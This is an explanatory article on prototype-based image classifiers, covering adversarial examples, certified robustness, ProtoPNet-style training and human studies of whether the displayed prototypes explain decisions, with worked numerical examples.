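# Prototype-Based Image Classifiers and Certified Robustness

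## What is a prototype classifier, and what would it mean to certify one?

A prototype-based image classifier assigns an image to a class by comparing it with a set of learned examples called prototypes, each with a fixed class label. The simplest version, the nearest prototype classifier, measures the distance from the image to every prototype and outputs the label of the closest one. The approach goes back to learning vector quantization, a family of methods that Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s. It remains attractive because a person can look at the prototypes and see what the model compared the image with. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, note that this makes such models a preferred choice in medicine, where clinical trials require interpretable models.

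For example, an image with only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), is a point in a square. Suppose training has produced one prototype for class A, at (0.1, 0.5), and one for class B, at (0.9, 0.5). A new image at (0.4, 0.9) differs from the A prototype by 0.3 in the first pixel and 0.4 in the second, so its straight-line distance from that prototype is 0.5. Its distance from the B prototype is about 0.64, so the classifier outputs A. The points equally far from both prototypes form the decision boundary, which here is the vertical line where the first pixel equals 0.5. Real models work the same way, but with more pixels and usually several prototypes per class.

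A nearest-neighbour classifier applies the same rule but uses every training image as a prototype. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that means storing 60,000 images. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, trained 4,000 prototypes instead and classified 97.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the nearest-neighbour rule.

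The two methods also differ in how stable their decisions are. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) proves that, under mild conditions, in regions of the data where either of two labels can occur, the change needed to flip a nearest-neighbour prediction shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Accuracy may still stay high. Roughly, a large enough sample puts an example with the opposite label right next to any given point in such a region. The paper's remedy is to delete training examples until those with opposite labels are at least a chosen distance apart. Training prototypes can have a similar effect, because they are free to move.

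### Whole images or parts, pixels or features

A prototype can represent a whole image, such as a typical handwritten 7, or part of one, such as a bird's beak. Part-prototype networks, of which ProtoPNet is the best known, compare regions of an image with learned part prototypes and add up the evidence for each class. A nearest prototype classifier, by contrast, uses only the closest prototype to decide the class.

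The other choice is the space in which the model measures distance. Comparing raw pixel values works for centred digits but poorly for photographs. For example, shifting a pattern of black and white stripes sideways by the width of one stripe turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, although a person would hardly notice. Most modern models therefore first pass the image through a deep neural network, the backbone, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. They measure distances in this feature space, and a last stage, the head, turns the distances into a class.

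A prototype classifier can compare features and still show the user images. The model in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) stores its prototypes as images and passes them through the backbone before each comparison, so a person can view them. For natural images, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) favours networks that reason from past cases, or whose internal features have separate meanings. Interpretable models for other kinds of data often use very few input variables, but an image classifier that used only a few pixels would explain little.

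### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, by moving each colour value of a photograph by 0.007 on the network's input scale. This is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

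Goodfellow and colleagues traced the weakness to the way small changes add up across many pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, and the weights have an average size of 0.5, then in an image of 784 pixels the sum rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 784, or about 3.9. That can be enough to change the class, even though no single pixel has changed visibly. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

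The literature mostly uses three norms to measure how small a change is. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest absolute change to any one pixel.

| Change to a 784-pixel greyscale image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel rises by 0.3, another falls by 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
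| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. A limit of 0.3 in ℓ∞ lets an attacker change every pixel by almost a third of the brightness range, while a limit of 0.3 in ℓ2 allows only about 0.011 per pixel if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that a robustness claim often cannot be tested without one. In most work on prototype classifiers, the attacker aims to make the model predict any wrong class. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack, whereas a "black-box" attacker has no access to the model's internals) and may make any change to the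 image up to a size ε in a given norm, as long as pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

Norm limits cover only a narrow range of what real attackers can do. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees produces a huge change in every norm, yet people recognise the picture just as easily. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits as a well-defined minimum test, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

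### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the model's answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel once, by ε, in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back inside the permitted set after each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest successful change by minimising the size of the change together with a measure of how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no manual tuning: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, a third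 gradient-based attack, and one that only queries the model. All of these can run against prototype classifiers. Voráček and Hein, for instance, applied AutoAttack by using the negative distance to each class's closest prototype as that class's score.

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable by producing an altered image that fools it. When an attack fails, either no such adversarial example exists within the limit or the search missed it. Past evaluations give good reason to suspect that the search missed it. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and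 Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, which other attack techniques can get around.

Croce and Hein (2020) describe one way this happens in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. When a model is almost 100% confident in the correct class, the loss that PGD normally uses goes flat, and the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant makes it this confident without changing any of its decisions. In one published defence, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD found few adversarial examples. The same attack became much more effective once Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant. They tested more than 50 published models and,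 for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was over ten percentage points.

Random testing is even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

### What a certificate adds

The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. In the two-pixel example, the closest boundary point to the image (0.4, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.9), so the robust radius is 0.1. For most neural networks, nobody can compute the robust radius exactly in reasonable time. A successful attack gives an upper bound on it. A certificate is a proven lower bound, so it covers every smaller change, including those from attacks not yet invented. In the example, any number up to 0.1 is a valid certificate. A quick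 formula called the hypothesis margin, which is half the difference between the two distances, gives 0.07.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, explains that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A model may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it, and another may have a radius that is easy to prove but too small to matter. The tutorial also points out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If the model misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

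The usual summary figures therefore count an image only if the model also classifies it correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model gets right. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the attacks the researchers tried. Certified accuracy at a size ε is the share it gets right with a certificate of at least ε. The following invented example has five test images and an attacker with a limit of 0.5.

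| Image | Correct when unaltered? | Certificate | True robust radius | Smallest successful change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | no | 0.6 | 0.8 | not attacked |

Clean accuracy is 80%. The attack breaks only image 4 within the limit, so empirical robust accuracy is 60%. The attack missed image 3, which is vulnerable at 0.4, so true robust accuracy is 40%. Only image 1 is both correct and certified at 0.5, so certified accuracy is 20%. Image 5 has a fairly large certificate, but it doesn't count because the image is misclassified. True robust accuracy always lies between the certified and empirical figures. A better attack can lower the empirical figure, and a better proof can raise the certified one, without any change to the model.

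The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be wide on real data. Voráček and Hein list GloRob, a neural network with built-in guarantees, at 62.8% certified accuracy and 81.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, for an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.58. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures. They could compute the robust radius of their own prototype classifier exactly, so both of its figures are 73.0%. The nearest-neighbour rule is almost as accurate on clean digits but reaches only 47.3% at this perturbation size.

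### Digits, photographs and the problem of features

Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. CUB-200, the usual test for part prototypes, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Attacks are typically much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so digits stay readable under large changes, and researchers commonly test at 0.3 in ℓ∞ or 1.58 in ℓ2. On CIFAR-10, common sizes are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 36/255 in ℓ2. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, alters each value by less than one step on the 8-bit scale.

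Certification is easiest when the model uses ℓ2 distance between pixels. The boundary between two prototypes is then a flat surface halfway between them, and the distance from a point to that surface takes one line of algebra to compute. But accuracy drops on images that are harder to classify than digits. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind that correctly classified 95.8% of MNIST test images but only 48.6% of CIFAR-10 test images. When Voráček and Hein measured distances in the features of AlexNet, an early deep network, their prototype classifier reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10.

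Deep features make prototype classifiers accurate on photographs, and the same proofs apply in feature space, where the geometry between prototypes is just as simple. But these proofs limit how far the features may move, while an attacker changes pixels. Khan and colleagues point out that an unconstrained backbone can turn an arbitrarily small change in the pixels into an arbitrarily large one in the features, so a radius certified in feature space may guarantee nothing about the image itself. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a related doubt about using distance between network features to measure how different two images look to a person, as computer-vision researchers often did. Adversarial examples showed that this measure was flawed, because they look the same as the original images but are classified differently.

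## How do deep networks learn whole-image and part prototypes?

A deep prototype classifier learns its backbone and its prototypes at the same time, so training shapes both the feature space and the positions of the prototypes in it. Each prototype is a list of perhaps 40 or 256 numbers that a person can't interpret, whereas a prototype in pixel space is itself a picture. Designers have mostly dealt with this either by training a second network to draw a picture of each prototype or by making each prototype coincide with a piece of a real training image.

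### Whole-image prototypes with a decoder

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained a second network, a decoder, alongside the backbone. The backbone is an encoder that compresses the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into 40 numbers, and the decoder restores the digit from those numbers. Together, the two networks form an autoencoder. Each of the model's 15 prototypes is a point in this 40-dimensional feature space, so the decoder can turn it into a picture.

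To classify a digit, the model computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these distances, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If each class had one prototype, with a weight of −1 between the two and zeros elsewhere, the model would be a nearest prototype classifier in feature space. Li and colleagues instead learn the weights during training, so their prototypes start without class labels and every distance affects every score.

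After training, most prototypes had one large negative weight, for the digit they looked like. The prototype that resembled a 0, for example, had a weight of −25.66 for class 0, so an image far from it got a much lower score for that class. One prototype looked like a 2, but its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) were more negative than its weight for 2 (−2.69).

Training minimises the sum E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂, where each λ sets the importance of its term (0.05 for all three on MNIST):

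- E is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls.
- R is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an image and the decoder's version of it.
- R₁ takes the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image and averages over the prototypes.
- R₂ takes the squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype and averages over the images.

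R₁ keeps the prototypes close to real data. This also makes the decoded prototypes look realistic, because nearby points in feature space decode to similar pictures. R₂ spreads the prototypes out so that every image has one nearby. Li and colleagues tested both terms on computer-generated pictures of cars, where the task was to identify which of 11 angles the car was seen from. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled each other and the set didn't cover the data.

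The prototypes barely reduced accuracy. The model classified 99.22% of MNIST test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar design. On the cars it reached 93.5%, against 94.2% without the interpretable parts. Its weak point was the decoder, which fails to produce realistic prototype images when the training data are natural photographs, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) in *This Looks Like That*.

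### From photograph to class score in ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues removed the decoder and let each prototype stand for part of an image. The backbone of their model, ProtoPNet, is a standard convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed by two small extra layers. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid. Each grid position holds a vector, usually called a patch, of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe the area around that place in the image. A prototype is a single vector of the same length, and each class has ten of them, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species of CUB-200.

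The model then computes its answer in four steps:

1. It measures the squared distance d² between every prototype and every patch.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + e)), where e is a small positive constant. The similarity is highest when the patch equals the prototype and falls towards zero as they move apart. The constant keeps it finite when d is zero.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity over all positions. A beak therefore counts the same wherever it appears in the photograph.
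4. For each class, it multiplies these highest similarities by weights and adds them up. Softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

A small example uses a 2 by 2 grid of patches, with two numbers per patch. There are two species, A and B, each with a head prototype and a wing prototype. The table gives the squared distances, and its last column gives the highest similarity, calculated using natural logarithms and e = 0.0001.

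| Prototype | Top left (0.2, 0.9) | Top right (0.8, 0.7) | Bottom left (0.1, 0.1) | Bottom right (0.4, 0.2) | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, head (0.4, 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 3.26 |
| A, wing (0.4, 0.4) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| B, head (0.2, 0.8) | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.61 |
| B, wing (0.9, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.61 |

Both head prototypes match the top left patch best, and both wing prototypes match the bottom right one. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, A scores about 6.5 and B about 6.2, so the model outputs A with a probability of 57%. A nearest prototype classifier would output B, because B's head prototype is the closest of the four. ProtoPNet scores A higher because A has two fairly good matches, while B has one very good match and one poor one.

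The example also shows that similarity rises steeply near a prototype. Reducing a squared distance from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the similarity by 1.35, while the same reduction from 0.73 to 0.70 raises it by only about 0.02. A small movement in feature space can therefore change a class score considerably if a patch is already close to a prototype.

### The three stages of training

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the head stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Chen and colleagues add two terms to the cross-entropy:

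- The cluster cost is the squared distance between the closest pair of a patch in the image and a prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. Lowering it gives each image at least one patch that closely matches a prototype of the right class.
- The separation cost is the same quantity for prototypes of all other classes, with a minus sign in front. Lowering it pushes patches away from the prototypes of wrong classes.

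If the example image is a training image of species A, it adds 0.04 to the first average and −0.01 to the second. Training would pull the patches and the prototypes of A together and push the top left patch away from the head prototype of B. The weight of −0.5 helps separate that patch from the B prototype, since a strong match with a B prototype lowers the score for A.

The second stage is projection. The training procedure replaces each prototype by the nearest patch from any training image of the same class:

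p ← the patch z, among all patches of training images of p's class, that minimises ‖z − p‖₂

From then on, the prototype is the feature vector of a piece of a real photograph. To display it, Chen and colleagues enlarge the prototype's similarity grid to the size of that photograph, then cut out the smallest rectangle containing every pixel whose similarity is in the top 5%. The cut-out shows where the match is, but a person may not see in it what the model responds to.

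The third stage adjusts only the head. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own, which drives most of these weights from −0.5 towards zero. The aim is to avoid arguments such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a warbler". With everything else fixed, the problem is convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Developers can repeat the three stages several times.

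On photographs cropped to the bird, single ProtoPNets classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of CUB-200 test images correctly, depending on the backbone. The same backbones without prototypes reached between 74.6% and 82.3%, and adding prototypes never lowered accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy was lower on uncropped photographs, at 72.7% to 75.7% for three single models. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on cropped images and 80.8% on full ones.

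### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

Projection moves every prototype, so it can change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues proved a condition under which it doesn't. Take an image that the model classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, write b for its position before projection, a for its position after, and z for the patch of the image closest to b. The theorem assumes that:

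- z is also the closest patch to a.
- For some number δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class moves by at most (√(1 + δ) − 1) × ‖z − b‖, and ‖z − b‖ is at most √(1 − δ).
- For the same δ, each prototype of any other class moves by at most θ × ‖z − b‖ − √e, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

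Projection then lowers the correct class's score by at most Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) and raises any other class's score by at most Δ. If the two highest scores were at least 2Δ apart before projection, the prediction stays the same.

Roughly, the first three assumptions are that the prototypes move only a little compared with their distance from the image's patches. With δ = 0.1, for instance, a prototype of the correct class may move by about 5% of that distance. The guarantee is loose, however, because the product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2. With ten prototypes per class, the two highest scores must therefore be more than 13.9 apart, even if the prototypes hardly move. In the example above, with two prototypes per class, the gap would have to exceed 2.8, but it is only 0.3. The last assumption also fails at the first projection, because the weights for other classes are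 still −0.5 then.

This theorem bounds how much a class score can change when the prototypes move in feature space and the image stays fixed. The bound resembles a robustness certificate, but because it assumes a fixed image, it gives no protection against someone who alters the image.

Projection seems to do little harm when training has already brought the prototypes close to real patches. In ProtoTree, a successor to ProtoPNet, prototypes were on average 0.002 away from their nearest training patch, and accuracy on CUB-200 was 82.2% both before and after projection. But ProtoPFormer, which uses a transformer backbone, omits projection because it lowered accuracy. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, suspect that ProtoPFormer's prototypes were too far from any patch.

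### Fewer prototypes

Ten prototypes per class soon add up to too many to inspect, and many are redundant because different species share features such as yellow feathers. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype networks, lists several remedies, including sharing prototypes between classes and pruning those that add little.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each branching point in this model, called ProtoTree, holds one prototype. The model finds the image patch closest to that prototype, at distance d, and sends the image right with weight exp(−d) and left with the remaining weight. At a distance of 0.2, 82% of the weight goes right and 18% goes left. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities, and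 the final answer is their average, weighted by how much of the weight reached each leaf.

A tree with nine levels of branching starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed the leaves that hardly favoured any class, which left about 202 prototypes, roughly one per species. Following only the most likely path through the tree, about eight prototypes long, caused almost no loss of accuracy. Because the tree can send an image left when a prototype is absent, it may identify a bird mainly by what it lacks. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) object that such explanations can be uninformative. A sparrow lacks red feathers and a long beak, but so do many other birds.

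Their own model, ProtoPool, also uses 202 prototypes for CUB-200 but goes back to adding up positive evidence. All classes share one pool of prototypes, and each class has a set of slots to fill from it. At first, every slot gives equal probability to all prototypes. During training, a technique called Gumbel-Softmax gradually concentrates each slot's probability on a single prototype while still allowing gradient descent. An extra loss term discourages a class from filling two slots with the same prototype. Choosing prototypes thus becomes part of ordinary training, although *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that projection and a final adjustment of the head still follow, as in ProtoPNet.

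ProtoPool also scores matches by "focal similarity", which is the highest similarity over all positions minus the average. In the worked example, the head prototype of A would score 3.26 − 1.76 = 1.50. A prototype that matches every position equally, such as one for blue sky, would score close to zero. Rymarczyk and colleagues introduced this score to keep prototypes from representing the background.

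### Angles and movable parts

TesNet, published in 2021, compares patches and prototypes by their direction in feature space. Its similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Extra loss terms keep the classes apart and push the prototypes of each class towards right angles with each other, so that they capture different things. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so ranking prototypes by either measure gives the same order.

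A ProtoPNet prototype also has a fixed shape, whereas a bird's head and wing change their relative positions when it turns. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) builds each prototype from four or nine parts that can move. For every position in the image, a small extra layer predicts how far each part should shift, and the model adds up the cosine similarities at the shifted places. During projection, all parts of a prototype must come from the same training photograph. The training loss also exaggerates the similarity between an image and prototypes of wrong classes by subtracting 0.1 from the angle between them, so the network has to separate the classes more widely to reduce the loss.

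Letting the parts move contributed little to accuracy. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the version with four parts per prototype scored 86.4% on full CUB-200 images whether or not the parts could move, while ProtoPNet scored 81.1% with the same backbone. Most of that improvement must therefore come from other changes, plausibly the switch to cosine similarity. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on a later design, ProtoPNeXt, identified cosine similarity as the main reason for the accuracy of recent prototype networks.

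Ma and colleagues applied movable parts to vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small square patches and compute a feature vector for each. In their ProtoViT, a prototype consists of several sub-prototypes. The model pairs the sub-prototype and patch that match best, then repeats the search among the rest. Each new patch must lie near the previous one, so the matched region stays in one piece. Learned switches turn off sub-prototypes that aren't needed to represent a concept, and the model rescales the total match score so that prototypes with fewer active sub-prototypes are not at a disadvantage.

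### Designs without projection

ProtoViT keeps the projection step. Ma and colleagues argue that without it a prototype has no definite picture, because even the closest training patch may be arbitrarily far away. Several recent designs have dropped it anyway. PIP-Net (2023) computes the dot product of each patch with each prototype (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results). It then applies softmax across the prototypes, so raising a patch's score for one prototype lowers its scores for the others. Its prototypes are the weights of the last layer of the backbone, and users see the training patches that activate each one most strongly. The head has no negative weights, and the model can abstain if nothing in the image matches. LucidPPN (2024) uses separate backbones for colour and shape, so users can see whether colour contributed to a match.

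Other designs, including MGProto and HyperPG, represent each prototype as a probability distribution with a centre and a spread rather than as a point. A patch matches well if it is likely under that distribution, so a prototype can allow more variation in some features than in others. Soria and colleagues count this among the main recent departures from ProtoPNet. Khan and colleagues' 2026 model stores its prototypes as whole images and needs neither a decoder nor projection.

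In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024), Saralajew, Rana and colleagues compared most of these models part by part and found only small changes from one to the next. The table below lists the main differences, where d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, except in the model of Li and colleagues, which measures d between whole images.

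| Model | Similarity | Projection | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | none; uses d² directly | no, but R₁ pulls prototypes towards training images | unrestricted weights |
| ProtoPNet | log((d² + 1)/(d² + e)), highest over positions | yes | penalty on weights for other classes |
| ProtoTree | exp(−d), highest over positions | yes, once after training | decision tree |
| TesNet | cosine or dot product | yes | penalty on weights for other classes |
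| Deformable ProtoPNet | cosine, summed over movable parts | yes | penalty on weights for other classes |
| ProtoPool | as ProtoPNet, minus the average over positions | yes | penalty on weights for other classes |
| PIP-Net | dot product followed by softmax | no | no negative weights |
| ProtoViT | cosine, summed over matched sub-prototypes | yes | penalty on weights for other classes |

### Accuracy on CUB-200

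The following figures are for single models. "iNaturalist" marks a backbone first trained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs instead of ImageNet.

| Model | Year | Backbone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped images | 2018 | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% |
| ProtoPNet, full images, retrained by Donnelly and colleagues | 2021 | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 81.1% |
| ProtoTree | 2020 | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 82.2% |
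| TesNet | 2021 | ResNet-152 | 82.8% |
| ProtoPool | 2021 | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 85.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2021 | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 86.4% |
| PIP-Net | 2023 | ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3% |
| ProtoViT | 2024 | CaiT-XXS 24 | 85.8% |
| Classification-by-Components, revised version | 2024 | ConvNeXt-tiny | 87.8% |

The best of these results, 87.8%, comes from Saralajew and colleagues. They replaced only the head of PIP-Net with a revised version of Classification-by-Components, which also counts the absence of a prototype as evidence. Groups of five models had earlier reached 87.2% for ProtoTree, 87.6% for ProtoPool and 87.8% for Deformable ProtoPNet. In 2020, Nauta and colleagues listed 87.5% for the best network without prototypes at the same image size, and up to 90.4% for networks that used larger images.

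The table is a poor guide to which prototype design is best, because accuracy also depends heavily on the backbone. In experiments by Donnelly and colleagues, Deformable ProtoPNet scored 86.4% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, but only 79.6% with the larger ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. The original ProtoPNet scored 81.1% with the same ResNet-50 and 74.3% with the ResNet-152. That difference of 6.8 points is larger than the 5.3 points that separate the two designs on the ResNet-50.

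## Do the prototypes shown to the user explain the decision?

Supporters of part-prototype networks describe them as interpretable by design. Most other methods try to explain a network after it is trained, often by fitting a simpler model to its outputs, and may misrepresent how it works. The similarities that a prototype network shows the user are ones it used to compute the class. Elhadri and colleagues trace ProtoPNet's reputation for interpretability to three properties: its head is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the training data.

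A ProtoPNet for CUB-200 has 2,000 prototypes, so the user sees only a few, usually the ten with the highest similarity, each next to the image region it matched. This display explains the decision only if the user can see why the regions matched, the closest matches influence the decision most, and the displayed prototypes are enough to determine the class. Researchers have found failures of all three conditions on ordinary images, without any attempt to manipulate the explanation.

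### Do matching regions look alike to people?

For *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge six part-prototype networks. They trained the networks on CUB-200, photographs of 196 car models, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. Participants had to pass a qualification test, and each batch of ten questions included two with known answers to catch careless work. Davoodi and colleagues outlined only the most strongly activated area of each image, because ProtoPNet's usual rectangle can include things that the prototype doesn't respond to.

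The study had three main tasks:

- Participants compared prototypes from two models and chose the one that highlighted a relevant, identifying part of the subject. They could also choose both or neither. They judged 1,304 pairs.
- Participants saw two matches, each consisting of a prototype and the region it had matched in a new image, and chose the one whose regions were conceptually closer. Again, they could choose both or neither. They judged 1,984 such pairs, all involving prototypes that were important to the decision.
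- Participants saw the ten most activated prototypes for an image, with their relative strengths and the classes they belonged to, and guessed which class the model had predicted. Numbers replaced the class names, so knowing about birds didn't help. They judged 607 of these explanations.

| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
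| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Almost all of TesNet's prototypes made sense on their own, but participants saw a resemblance in fewer than half of its matches. The true rates may be a little higher, since someone comparing two matches side by side may pass over an acceptable one for a better one. Even so, every model's rate was far too low for a user to assume that a match would show a resemblance.

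The way these models learn helps explain this. To classify an image correctly, a model only needs the image to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of other classes, even if it is far from all of them. Davoodi and colleagues saw this most clearly when they gave TesNet one prototype for each of the seven animal groups. It classified about 88% of the images correctly, although the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. High similarity scores don't guarantee a resemblance either. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case in which ProtoTree gave matches scores between 0.960 and 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, even though the regions may look unrelated to a person.

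People did much better on the third task. They could usually work out what the model had decided, except with ProtoPool, whose prototypes each belong to several classes. However, they could do much of this by comparing the class numbers and strengths, without judging whether any of the pictures looked alike, so the task mainly tested whether people can follow the scoring rule. It also left out every image for which using only the top ten prototypes would have changed the model's decision. This excluded most images for ProtoPool, since only 12% of its decisions on CUB-200 stayed the same with ten prototypes.

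### Colour, shape or texture

Even when two regions look alike, the user may misunderstand why they matched. A prototype showing a pelican's head could match an image because of the white neck, the beak's orange color or the beak's shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) measures how much such properties matter by changing one at a time in an image and recording how far the image's similarity to the prototype falls.

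They tested five properties. They shifted the hue, reduced the contrast, and reduced the saturation by blending the image with a grey version of itself. They distorted shapes by moving the pixels along a wave, and removed texture with a filter that smooths out fine detail. They adjusted the strength of each change so that, on average, all five moved the image equally far in feature space. Otherwise a property could have seemed important only because its change was stronger.

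The importance of a property for one image is g − ĝ, where g and ĝ are the similarities at the same position in the image before and after the property is changed. A prototype's overall importance score averages this difference over all training images, weighting each image by g. Suppose a hue shift lowers the similarity by 1.0 in an image where g is 4, and by 0.1 in an image where g is 1. The plain average is 0.55, but the weighted average is (4 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.1)/5 = 0.82. The weighting reduces the influence of images that don't contain the part, where no change could make much difference.

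Nauta and colleagues applied this to a ProtoPNet for CUB-200. Saturation and contrast had only moderate effects, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. Some results contradicted what a person would guess from the picture:

- One prototype showed red webbed feet. Hue mattered most and shape mattered little, so the prototype responded to red feet whether or not they were webbed.
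- Another showed a red eye, but hue had little importance. The images that matched it best had dark and light stripes around the eye.
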